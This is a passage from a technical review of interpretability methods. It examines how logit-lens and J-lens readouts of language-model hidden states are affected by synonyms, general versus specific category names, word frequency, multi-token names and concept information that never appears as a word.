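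Several results support the idea that names with similar meanings have similar directions. According to *Probability Signature* (2025), the similarity between tokens' unembedding vectors follows the similarity of the text around those tokens in the training data. Synonyms tend to occur in similar surroundings, so their vectors should be similar too. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows what the J-lens does with them. Any matrix can be written as a sum of separate channels, each with an input direction $b_i$, an output direction $a_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. The J-lens direction of a token is then

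$$v_w = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(a_i^\top u_w)\, b_i$$

Two tokens with similar rows $u_w$ get similar weights in this sum, so their directions are also similar. If the rows differ mainly along weak channels, the tokens' J-lens directions are more alike than the rows are.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that token vectors cluster tightly when they represent variants of the same word in capitalization or form, and are less alike when the words are related only in meaning. The scores for "Person" with and without a leading space should therefore rise and fall together more reliably than the scores for "person" and "guy".

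Context can also separate words that are synonyms elsewhere. When He, Shen and colleagues applied a logit lens to Qwen3.5-2B on a sentence about a programmer who "reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit of "bug" was 20.37 higher than that of "insect", which makes "bug" about 700 million times as probable. Most of the difference came from directions for software defects, which would contribute much less in a sentence about beetles. So whether two words share a concept's score depends on what else the state represents.

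The choice of lens can determine which of several words for a concept ranks first. He, Shen and colleagues computed J-lenses for Ministral-3-8B from English and from Chinese text and applied them to the same hidden states. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt. Two lenses computed from different samples of the same language gave different top tokens for at most 10% of prompts. But the same shared direction contributed most to both the English and Chinese lenses' top tokens on up to 78% of prompts at one layer. In those cases, the hidden state seems to have carried a meaning common to both languages, and the lens determined which language's word for it ranked first.

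### Lists that repeat one concept

Crowding of this kind is easy to see in the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions and add it to the hidden state. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) projected each head's output onto the vocabulary. On "The capital city of Japan is", the top five tokens for one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were "cities" with and without a leading space, "Cities", the Chinese word for city, and "towns". When the prompt asked which company produces the Mini E, the same head gave "companies" with and without a leading space, "Companies" and "firms".

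These names appear together at the top, as a shared direction would produce, with no rival concept separating them as "dog" did in the twelve-word example. Most are variants of one word, consistent with the tight clusters in *Representational Capacity*, but "towns" and "firms" are different words. Someone who scored only "town" or "firm" would get an inaccurate picture of what the head contributes.

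Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a head as describing the task if any of its top ten tokens is on a prepared list of terms. They also tested whether the model uses these heads' outputs. Copying the average outputs into prompts that contained only "Japan:" made the model more likely to name the capital, so the heads' top tokens reflect information that affects the model's answers. But each head's output is only one part of the hidden state, and the full state's top tokens may differ.

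Full hidden states can show a similar pattern. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words and applied a J-lens at each comma. After eight animals, animal words dominated the readout, including some that appeared only later in the list. The researchers interpret this as the model representing the category through the directions of its many members. Those members are not synonyms, but the result shows that one idea can raise the scores of dozens of words at once. For the same reason, the researchers warn against treating the number of active word directions, typically about 25 at one position, as the number of concepts.

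### What a sparse decomposition does with synonyms

To get less repetitive lists, researchers sometimes approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few word directions with weights of zero or more. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) describes one such procedure, matching pursuit. It begins with the whole state as the remainder, $\rho_0 = h$, and at each step $k$ picks the word whose direction gives the highest inner product with what is left:

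$$w_k = \arg\max_w \; v_w^\top \rho_{k-1}$$

It then recalculates the weights $a_j$ of all the words picked so far to fit the state as closely as possible, and subtracts the result:

$$\rho_k = h - \sum_{j \le k} a_j v_{w_j}$$

The procedure repeats until it has up to 16 words or no word has a positive score.

Suppose "man" and "person" have directions of length 1 with a cosine of $\kappa$ between them. Both score $m$ on the hidden state, with "man" ahead by a hair. The procedure picks "man" and subtracts it, which removes most of what "person" had in common with it. The remaining score of "person" is

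$$m - \kappa m = (1-\kappa)\,m$$

If the cosine is 0.9, "person" keeps a tenth of its score. "Dog" started with a score of half of $m$, and its direction is at right angles to those of "man" and "person", so it keeps its full score and comes next. The list is now "man, dog", with one word for each concept.

This is a good summary for a human reader, but it makes it riskier to score one fixed word. "Person" nearly tied for first in the ranked list, but its weight may now be zero. A tiny change in the hidden state could reverse the roles of "man" and "person", so the weight of either word can jump between similar images. If the procedure later adds "person", the refit gives each word a weight of $m/(1+\kappa)$. With a cosine of 0.9, this is about 0.53 times $m$, so the concept's score is still split between the two words.

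Sparse decomposition removes some duplicates and leaves others, depending on how parallel their directions are. Schäfer and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.4 for pairs such as "now" and "Now". At that cosine, "person" would keep 60% of its score and enter the list before "dog".

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) show both outcomes in *Head Pursuit*. They point out that a logit lens amounts to a single step of matching pursuit, and compare the two methods on attention heads of Mistral-7B, using trivia questions as prompts.

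| Head's apparent topic | Top five by logit lens | Top five by matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton |
| Nationality | American, Americans, California, America, American | British, American, European, German, English |

For the politics head, matching pursuit replaces four entries about the pandemic with one, which makes room for three politicians. For the nationality head, it keeps a single form of "American" but lists both "British" and "English". Part of the difference from the logit-lens list may come from how Basile and colleagues combined the questions. Their matching pursuit selects words that fit all questions jointly, while the logit-lens list contains the tokens that appeared most often in the top five for individual questions.

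Researchers can guard against dropped synonyms by reporting a ranking of tokens by inner product alongside the sparse decomposition. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports both for the directions it studies, using J-lens directions for the decomposition. If "person" is missing from the sparse list but high in the ranking, another word such as "man" has probably taken its place. If "person" is low in both, a synonym in the decomposition can't explain the low ranking.

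## When the readout names a concept more generally or more specifically

The top word in a readout can correctly describe what the model is processing and still differ from the word a researcher expected. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a goalkeeper diving for a ball, and a researcher projects the hidden state for part of the goalkeeper's shirt onto the vocabulary. The researcher expects "goalkeeper", but the top words are "player", "man" and "person". Each of these leaves out something that "goalkeeper" includes, so they don't share one concept's score as "man" and "guy" might. Whether the readout counts as correct depends on how the researcher marks it.

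### Marking the goalkeeper

Exact matching accepts only "goalkeeper". A synonym list also accepts "goalie" but still rejects "player". The researcher could add "player", "man" and "person" to the list, but then a readout for a striker would also count as a match.

A third option gives partial credit. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, apply it to the written answers of image-reading models, and it works equally well for single words. They place the answer and the correct label in a tree of categories and compare the two paths from the root. If $A(v)$ is the set of categories on the path to $v$, including $v$ itself, an answer $\hat v$ for the label $v$ gets

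$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A(\hat v)\cap A(v)|}{|A(\hat v)|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A(\hat v)\cap A(v)|}{|A(v)|}$$

Precision falls when the answer contains something wrong, and recall falls when it leaves something out. F1, their harmonic mean, combines them.

In a small example tree, the path to the label runs through "thing", "person", "player" and "goalkeeper". "Man" is another branch under "person", "striker" is another under "player", and "dog" is under "animal". The last column shows whether a careful judge who sees the photograph thinks the word is true of the figure.

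| Top word | Exact match | Synonym list | Precision | Recall | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goalkeeper | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| goalie | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| player | no | no | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | yes |
| person | no | no | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | yes |
| man | no | no | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | yes |
| striker | no | no | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | no |
| dog | no | no | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | no |

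The false answer "striker" gets a higher F1 than the true answer "person". Reporting precision and recall separately avoids this, because only "person" has a precision of 1. Separate scores don't help with "man", which is true of the figure but loses precision because the tree puts men and players on separate branches. The method requires a tree with one path to each category, so where Wikidata had several, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues kept the longest. The scores also depend on how many levels the tree has. Inserting "athlete" between person and player lowers the recall of "person" from 0.5 to 0.4.

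Ordinary measures of text similarity are poor substitutes for precision and recall. On pairs of labels from two large taxonomies, exact matching had a rank correlation of at most 0.07 with either one, as expected, since it scores nearly every pair zero. The best alternative used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture, and its correlations were only 0.34 to 0.49.

A human judge handles "man" and "striker" correctly without a tree of word meanings, and a language model can do the same job for less money if it is accurate enough. But the judge will accept "person" and even "thing" if the question is whether the word is true of the man, and reject both if the question is whether it identifies his role.

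*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) uses a stricter rule, "hierarchical consistency", which gives a question-answering model credit only if it correctly answers both the original question and every version that substitutes a more general word. An equivalent rule for readouts would require "goalkeeper", "player" and "person" all to score highly. Whether that is reasonable depends on how a hidden state represents general and specific categories.

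### The level that people and models prefer

Choosing the word to expect in a readout also means choosing how general it should be. Psychologists call the level at which people usually name things the basic level, such as "apple" rather than "fruit" or "Granny Smith". *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) explains that this level isn't fixed. The preference for it may be stronger for typical examples, and experts may handle more specific categories just as easily as basic ones in their own field. A football reporter, for example, may write "goalkeeper" where someone else would write "player".

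Image-reading models seem to shift in a similar way. Sawyer and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D to describe the main subject of 28,250 photographs in as few words as possible. The basic-level word appeared in 60% of Llama's outputs and 52% of Molmo's. When the models were asked to answer as experts in the relevant field, the figures fell to 54% and 49%.

These figures come from word matching, so they share the weakness of the first column in the table. Sawyer and colleagues counted every output without the expected word as more general or more specific, although some may have been synonyms or mistakes. The expert prompt also made the models use part of a 30-token limit to state their expertise, which may account for some of the drop.

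Below the basic level, the number of words varies widely between concepts. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things. Counting only answers that at least 10% of participants gave, they found one kind of "sunflower" but 31 kinds each of "dog" and "pasta". Specific names are also often phrases, such as "electric car", and a lens that scores single tokens can't show them whole. This probably pushes readouts towards more general words, whatever the state represents.

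### Categories as directions

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes a precise account of how a model's final layer represents categories at different levels of generality. The paper first whitens the rows of the unembedding matrix, which means shifting and rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A matching change to the final hidden state keeps the model's probabilities the same. The symbol $\tilde u_w$ denotes the whitened row of token $w$.

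They then look for a vector $q_c$ for each category $c$. Pushing the final state along $q_{\text{animal}}$ should make words for animals more probable without favouring one animal over another. Such a push changes the difference between the logits of "cat" and "dog" by $q_{\text{animal}}^\top(\tilde u_{\text{cat}} - \tilde u_{\text{dog}})$, which therefore has to be zero. It follows that all animal words have the same inner product with the category vector. With a suitable choice of origin and length,

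$$q_c^\top \tilde u_w = \begin{cases} \|q_c\|^2 & \text{if } w \text{ belongs to category } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A similar argument covers categories inside other categories. Making the output more likely to be about animals shouldn't favour birds over mammals, so $q_{\text{animal}}$ must be at right angles to $q_{\text{bird}} - q_{\text{animal}}$. The vector for birds is then the vector for animals plus a perpendicular refinement. For the man in the photograph, this gives

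$$q_{\text{goalkeeper}} = q_{\text{person}} + (q_{\text{player}} - q_{\text{person}}) + (q_{\text{goalkeeper}} - q_{\text{player}})$$

where the three parts are at right angles to one another.

### Why the word "animal" differs from the category

The word "animal" is one of several words in the category of animals. Its row has the same inner product with $q_{\text{animal}}$ as the rows for "cat" and "dog", but it also contains whatever distinguishes "animal" from those words. Pushing a state along $q_{\text{animal}}$ raises the scores of all three words equally. Pushing it along the row for "animal" raises that word's score more than the other two, at least if the rows have similar lengths. A lens uses the row to score the state, so it measures how strongly the state promotes the word, which can differ from how strongly it promotes the category.

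The equations imply that a readout can be more specific than the information in the state, which Park and colleagues don't point out. If the state is exactly $q_{\text{player}}$, then "player", "goalkeeper" and "striker" all get the same boost, because all three belong to the category of players. Any small addition to the state could then put "goalkeeper" on top.

Now suppose that the state is exactly $q_{\text{goalkeeper}}$. The word "goalkeeper" gets a boost, but "player" and "person" get none, because neither names a kind of goalkeeper. Yet the state contains the whole of $q_{\text{person}}$, as its inner product with that vector shows:

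$$q_{\text{person}}^\top q_{\text{goalkeeper}} = \|q_{\text{person}}\|^2$$

A researcher who scores the word "person" would miss a category that the category vector fully detects. The state would also fail a test of hierarchical consistency, although nothing is wrong with the state. Real states contain much more than one category vector, including information about which word suits the context, so "player" can still come first for a goalkeeper. The example shows only that a low score for a general word is weak evidence that the state lacks the general category.

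### How well the geometry holds up

Park and colleagues tested their account on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, using categories from WordNet. For Gemma, they kept the 593 noun categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary, which probably excludes categories as narrow as goalkeepers. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. These held-out words scored close to the predicted value, while random words scored close to zero. When the researchers shuffled the rows among the words, the held-out words also scored close to zero.

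They also calculated the effect of pushing a state from scientists towards contestants. The push raises the logits of contestant words relative to scientist words by 14.4 on average. It changes the average logit difference between words for athletes and words for players by only −0.15, but this change varies across pairs of words with a standard deviation of 1.14. A change of one standard deviation alters the odds between two words about threefold. Even a push meant to carry only general information can therefore reorder the specific words in a readout.

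The claim about right angles is more open to dispute. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports the same pattern for opposites such as joy and sadness, for nonsense categories and for random unembedding matrices. It attributes the pattern to whitening, which pushes rows towards right angles, and to the fact that random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly at right angles anyway. The post responds to a 2024 workshop version of the work, and the version published in 2025 includes a control that answers part of the objection. When the researchers drew separate 70% samples for the parent and child categories, the right angles remained with the real rows but disappeared with shuffled ones. They also disappeared without whitening, so they don't describe the unwhitened coordinates that a logit lens uses. The objection does not explain why the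 vectors also pick out held-out words, which is the result that matters most for readouts.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the pattern without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and this tendency fades roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet steps between them. From this alone, they derive vectors whose main directions first separate plants from animals, then birds from fish. They found a similar arrangement in Gemma-2B's unembedding rows, and vectors built from the fitted curve also reproduced the near-right angles.

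The curve for the organisms example implies a cosine of about 0.29 between words one step apart, such as "animal" and "bird", and about 0.08 between "bird" and "fish". The row for "animal" therefore gives "animal" more than three times the score of "bird", whereas the ideal category vector would score them equally.

All of this concerns the final layer, but Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied intermediate layers and included names that span several tokens. They learned linear maps from the state for a member, such as Lionel Messi, to a later state for its category, such as "soccer player", and inverted the maps to get a direction for each category. On parts of the hierarchy held out from training, the best-matching direction was that of the correct category for 85 to 92% of examples about people, depending on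 the model.

Adding one category's direction and subtracting another's changed the model's preferred category less reliably, in 25 to 69% of cases involving people. In Qwen3 14B, reading the category succeeded in 85% of these cases and changing it succeeded in 25%, so a direction can be useful for reading a category from a state but have little effect on the output.

One level can also be wrong while another is right. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions placed the Chinese city of Leping in the wrong country, India, but in the correct region, Eastern Asia. They classified a dolphin correctly as a cetacean but then wrongly as a fish. A correct specific word therefore doesn't guarantee that the state supports the right general category, or the reverse. Each item in these hierarchies had only one parent, so the study didn't test cases like the goalkeeper, who is both a man and a player.

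The hidden states for a broad category may also not cluster in one compact region. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted a cone-shaped region to the states for each concept and measured how well it separated new members from non-members, with 0.5 meaning no separation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, concepts defined by particular words averaged 0.786, and categories labelled by human annotators averaged 0.566. The word-defined concepts had an advantage because their members share the same input tokens. Still, the low score for labelled categories is a reason not to expect one direction to capture a broad category at every layer.

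### Oranges, lemons and fruit across layers

A readout's top word can be more general at some layers than at others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. At intermediate layers, the top words included "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused". In the last layers, the lens showed "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

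Gurnee and colleagues interpret the intermediate words as an abstract description of the task. "Thoughts" and "imagine" support this interpretation, because neither word names an orange at any level of generality. "Fruit" is more ambiguous. It could be part of that description, a more general name for the content that appears elsewhere as "orange", or an echo of the instruction, which contains the word "fruits". A shift between "fruit" and "orange" in the readout therefore may not be a change of subject between fruit in general and oranges.

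"Orange" is ambiguous as well. By the equations above, a state that represents only the category of citrus fruits would raise "orange" and "lemon" equally and leave "fruit" unchanged. "Orange" could then rank first because it is the more common word, even though the state does not represent oranges specifically.

The change from one layer's lens to the next could also swap the ranks of "fruit" and "orange" if their scores are nearly equal. Part of an apparent shift in meaning may therefore be a shift between general and specific words. We can't tell how much from the citrus example, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't design it to separate the two kinds of shift.

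Differences in how general the words are can't explain every such change. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then to "seven". The last step is a real change in content, because nine is not a more general name for seven, and it matches the order of the calculation. The earlier step from "arithmetic" to "nine" is more like the citrus case, since it goes from a topic to something within it.

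Researchers could test for a change of level by tracking the scores of "fruit", "orange", "lemon" and a few unrelated words, such as "hammer", through all the layers. The unrelated words are necessary because raw scores from different lenses have no common scale. If "fruit" stays equally far above "hammer" while "orange" overtakes "fruit", the state has probably become more specific without losing the general category. If "fruit" falls to about the same score as "hammer", the state may have lost the category or merely stopped favouring its general name. A direction learned from many kinds of fruit could help distinguish these cases. Researchers could also instruct the model to concentrate on oranges, without mentioning fruit anywhere in the prompt. If "fruit" still appears at the intermediate layers, it can't have been copied from the instruction.

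## Other reasons a concept's word can be missing

If "person" is missing from the top ten words for the part of the picture showing the man's coat, but "man", "guy" and "human" are there, they have probably taken its place. If no word for a person is there, synonyms are a poor explanation, because a score split among a dozen names should still leave most of them well above unrelated words. Instead, the lens may not suit the layer, common words may fill the list whatever the picture shows, the name may span several tokens, or the model may use the information without making any word more likely. Any of these problems can make a concept with many names look weaker than a concept with one if it affects the two unequally, so each needs its own test.

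### Layers that the lens can't read

The logit lens decodes every layer as if its hidden states were in the final layer's coordinates. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), hidden states aren't in token coordinates until very late in a model. In earlier layers, the scores of all words can be meaningless, whether a concept has one name or several.

The J-lens corrects for this with an average linear map, and Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out where the correction goes wrong. Let $f$ be the function that turns a hidden state $h$ into the average of the final-layer states at its own and later positions. The best linear approximation to $f$, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

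$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The J-lens uses the average of $f$'s local slopes instead. That average equals $W^*$ if the hidden states follow a normal distribution, but can differ from it if they don't. Even $W^*$ misses any curvature in $f$. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they are smaller in layers closer to the output, which would explain why J-lens readouts of early layers are mostly noise.

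A concept's word may also be missing because early states contain nothing to read. Gurnee and colleagues can't rule this out, and one of their experiments gives it some support. They gave a model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of two countries' input vectors. Without using a lens, they measured how close the resulting state was to each country's. In early layers, the state's position followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, the state jumped to one country or the other. J-lens readouts become meaningful at about the same depth, so their failure before that may partly reflect a real change in the model.

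Researchers can test whether synonyms explain a missing word by checking a concept with one usual name. If "dog" doesn't appear for dogs at the same layer, synonyms aren't needed to explain the absence of "person". Researchers can also check whether any words stand out at all by measuring the excess kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. A synonym split should leave it high, since a dozen names would still stand out among many thousands of tokens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was near zero in the first third of the model.

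Switching to a tuned lens at early layers is risky because the words it shows may have nothing to do with the input. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's learned matrix did almost nothing at those layers, and that its better predictions came from adding the same vector to every state.

### Common words that fill the list

GPT-2's final normalisation also adds a fixed vector $\beta$ to every state, which gives each token $w$ an extra score of $\beta^\top u_w$ regardless of the input. In a replication of the J-lens on GPT-2 small, this extra score correlated with the logarithm of the token's frequency at 0.66. A lens can therefore get good ranks by favouring common words.

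The replication compared the ranks that the J-lens and the logit lens gave to the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrix, it appeared to do better than the logit lens at seven layers. But its top five tokens were then all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. Removing the extra score worsened the logit lens's rank for the right token at the earliest layer from 43 to 910.

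The J-lens's worse overall performance is not entirely surprising, since Gurnee and colleagues also found it worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. They consider this acceptable in a tool for finding unspoken concepts. In GPT-2, the J-lens was worse even at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to justify, but the replication covered only two small models.

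Common words can have an advantage without a fixed vector like GPT-2's. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, split each final logit into an average part and a part specific to the prompt:

$$z_w = \bar h^\top u_w + (h - \bar h)^\top u_w$$

Here $h$ is the normalised final state and $\bar h$ is its average over many prompts. The $\bar h$ part is linked to word frequency, so a rare word needs more support from the prompt to rank first. However, frequency was not the main obstacle in tests on factual questions that models answered wrongly. Removing the frequency direction from the state rarely made the right answer rank first.

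*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) shows how common words can hide a concept in the model Phi-2. In the middle layers, the logit lens gives words such as "not" and "more" for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Subtracting one state from the other cancels what they share, and the difference gives "delicious" and "flavor".

A high rank in such a difference can still mean little, because a token with a long unembedding row gets a high score from a weak alignment. At the word "dog" in layer 5, "fried" comes first, but its direction accounts for only 0.6% of the squared length of the difference. With $V$ tokens and $d$ coordinates, chance alignments can reach about

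$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

In Phi-2, that limit is 0.89%. "Delicious" clearly passes it at the word "was" in layer 24, where it reaches 1.9%.

Subtraction reduces the effect of frequency, but it can't be used to separate frequency from synonymy, because it also cancels any fixed share that a name such as "guy" takes. A better test uses concepts that have only one name, where that name is rare. If those names score as low as equally rare names for a person, frequency is enough to explain the result. A quicker clue is the top of the list, where punctuation and function words suggest frequency and other names for a person suggest synonymy.

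### Names longer than one token

Each row of the unembedding matrix belongs to a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens, such as "black hole", has no row of its own. In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and Llama-3.1-8B has to identify a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, and a reader could easily take the word for a colour. Gurnee and colleagues report similar fragments, "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the restriction to single tokens among the J-lens's unsolved problems.

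Adding up the scores of a name's parts doesn't help much, because "black hole" and "hole black" get the same total. Gurnee and colleagues tested 126 questions whose unspoken intermediate step had a name of one to four tokens. The J-lens found one-token concepts well, but its success fell sharply for longer ones, and averaging the scores of the parts made no difference. A lens they built from passages leading up to each whole word did about equally well at every length, so the longer concepts were in the states but the one-token readout missed them.

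A word's first fragment is a useful clue but often doesn't identify the whole word. When the five models in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* received the right first token along with the original prompt, they completed the concept in 89.9% of cases. But the prompt also contains clues, so this doesn't show that the hidden state contained the whole concept. A stricter test took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and split each in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The first fragment alone was enough to identify the right word's direction in only 29 to 58% of cases, depending on the model.

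Token length can easily be mistaken for a synonym effect, because the rarer, more specific names for a person may be split into several tokens and drop out of the readout while "dog" stays in. Researchers can tokenize every name beforehand and look for its first token in the readout. They can also compare concepts that each have only one name, using names of different lengths. If concepts with long names disappear as often as the concept with many names, the number of names need not be the cause.

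### Information that never becomes a word

A hidden state can contain a distinction that no word in the readout expresses. Tuomi trained a linear probe to separate foods such as "steak" from animals such as "poodle", then applied it to the word "dog" in "hot dog" and "cold dog". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe classified the hot dog as food and the cold dog as an animal with near certainty. Yet when the difference between the two states was read out as words, the highest-ranked food word was only around rank 60. Competition between synonyms such as "tasty" and "delicious" can't explain this, because no food word ranked near the top.

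A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task when researchers add it to a hidden state. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed function vectors for 12 tasks by subtracting the model's average state without examples from its average state after 15 worked examples. Adding the vector for capitals to the model's state on a prompt about France should make it answer "Paris". Nadaf also applied a logit lens to the states without the added vector and checked whether the answer's token reached the top ten at any layer.

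In 10 of 72 combinations of six models and 12 tasks, steering worked in more than 10% of cases but the lens found the answer in fewer than 10%. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, steering succeeded in 88.0% of cases and the lens in 5.6%. The reverse pattern occurred in only three combinations. In a separate count of 14 gaps where steering worked but the lens failed, a simplified tuned lens, which only rescales and shifts each coordinate, closed one. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the original 10 combinations.

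The gap partly reflects how Nadaf scored the two methods. Steering succeeded if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens had to show the correct token for the next position. The last layer's readout is the model's own prediction, so the 5.6% there suggests that the unsteered model was not about to name the capital. There may therefore have been little for the lens to detect. After steering, the lens still showed the answer in at most 7.8% of cases, although most of the model's replies contained it. Many of those replies probably began with another token, perhaps a spelling variant of the answer.

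The vectors themselves are stronger evidence that a direction can control a model without resembling a word. Even for tasks with more than 90% success, such as forming plurals, the vectors' top tokens were fragments like "deo" and "aber". A longer list of synonyms wouldn't make such a readout clearer.

Probes need a control before their results can show that information is present. Nadaf's nonlinear probe ranked an object's correct colour in its top ten in 82 to 88% of cases, but a control probe trained on shuffled answers did at least as well because there are so few colours to choose from. Ruscio and Thompson use a similar control and also require the right answer to outscore wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities when the answer is a city.

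### How much of a concept the J-lens can see

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how much of a concept's representation lies along word directions. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They approximated this vector with the best combination of 16 J-lens directions, each of which corresponds to a word. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

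To see which part the model uses, the researchers asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the item's direction with another item's and counted how often the new item reached the top five predictions. They ran a similar test on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, counting a success when the final answer changed to match the new concept. In this second test, the word-indexed part used 25 directions and held about 10 to 15% of the variance.

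| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five | Final answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Word-indexed part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant word coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For reading, a low word score therefore gives little information about most of the concept vector. The other 93% or so can't consist mainly of overlooked synonyms, because the approximation could use any 16 words, including other names for the same concept. For causal use, the word directions matter far more than their share of the variance suggests. The last row shows that even the remainder works mostly by changing the word directions at later layers.

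However, the researchers rescaled all the swaps to the same size. A part with 6 to 7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so they had to enlarge it much more than the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore show that word directions are more effective at equal length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

The model also does some tasks without using the word directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo rather than Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another test, the model broke lines of text at roughly the right column, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked how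 long a line was.

As the line-length test suggests, researchers can rule out synonyms by keeping the text the same and changing only whether the question requires the model to name the concept. If the word appears only when the model has to name the concept, synonyms can't explain why it's missing from the other version, because the concept has the same names in both. A better lens won't always reveal the concept either because, as *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) points out, computation in attention patterns, or in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't register, stays invisible whichever lens researchers use.

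### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

To measure the effect of having many names, researchers need pairs of concepts that differ in little else.

| Variable | How to match it |
|---|---|
| Layer, position and lens | Use the same ones for both concepts, at layers where other single-named concepts are readable |
| Strength of the concept in the state | Choose examples that a probe detects equally well, and check the probe against shuffled labels |
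| Word frequency | Match the words' counts in text like the training data, and their average scores when the concept is absent |
| Length of the unembedding row | Match it, or compare cosines as well as raw scores |
| Tokens per name | Use names that are single tokens and have equally many spelling variants |
| Ambiguity | Avoid words with several common meanings |
| Level of generality | Compare basic-level names with each other |
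| Prompt and task | Mention neither concept, and require the model to name both or neither |
| Competing content | Keep the other objects or topics the same |

*Sparse Readout Prism* notes that every sense of "bug" shares one unembedding row. A high score for the word may therefore come from insects or from software.

Small differences in the prompt can affect the readout as much as the concept does. Tuomi compared a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture. When both ended in "dull", the difference between the model's states gave words such as "literary" and "seminar" from early layers on. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference instead gave word endings such as "ly" and "ers", and the topic became readable only in the last few layers. The prompts' likely next words also need to match. After "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan",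 the model predicts "is" in both cases, and the difference shows general words for places and money. One token later, the predicted words differ, and the readout shows "Tokyo" and "yen" instead.

Frequency is the hardest variable to match, because having many names makes each name rarer. Matching concepts by total mentions leaves each synonym rarer than a concept's only name would be, so it measures the full effect of having several names. If the individual words are matched in frequency instead, the comparison tests only whether names compete beyond what their rarity explains. Depending on which comparison a study reports, it could find a large effect or none at all from the same hidden states.

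## What tests on language models show

No published study of text models seems to compare concepts that have many names with concepts that have only one, while holding word frequency, token length and other variables equal. There also seems to be no study that tests whether readouts get worse as a concept's number of synonyms rises. The available evidence comes from studies with other aims, in which researchers had to choose which words would stand for a concept. In several of these studies, a different choice could have changed the conclusion.

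### Do models think in English?

The best-known case is the claim that language models think in English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 models prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese after four solved examples. They applied the logit lens at the last position in each layer and tracked the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English translation. Neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the model. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer.

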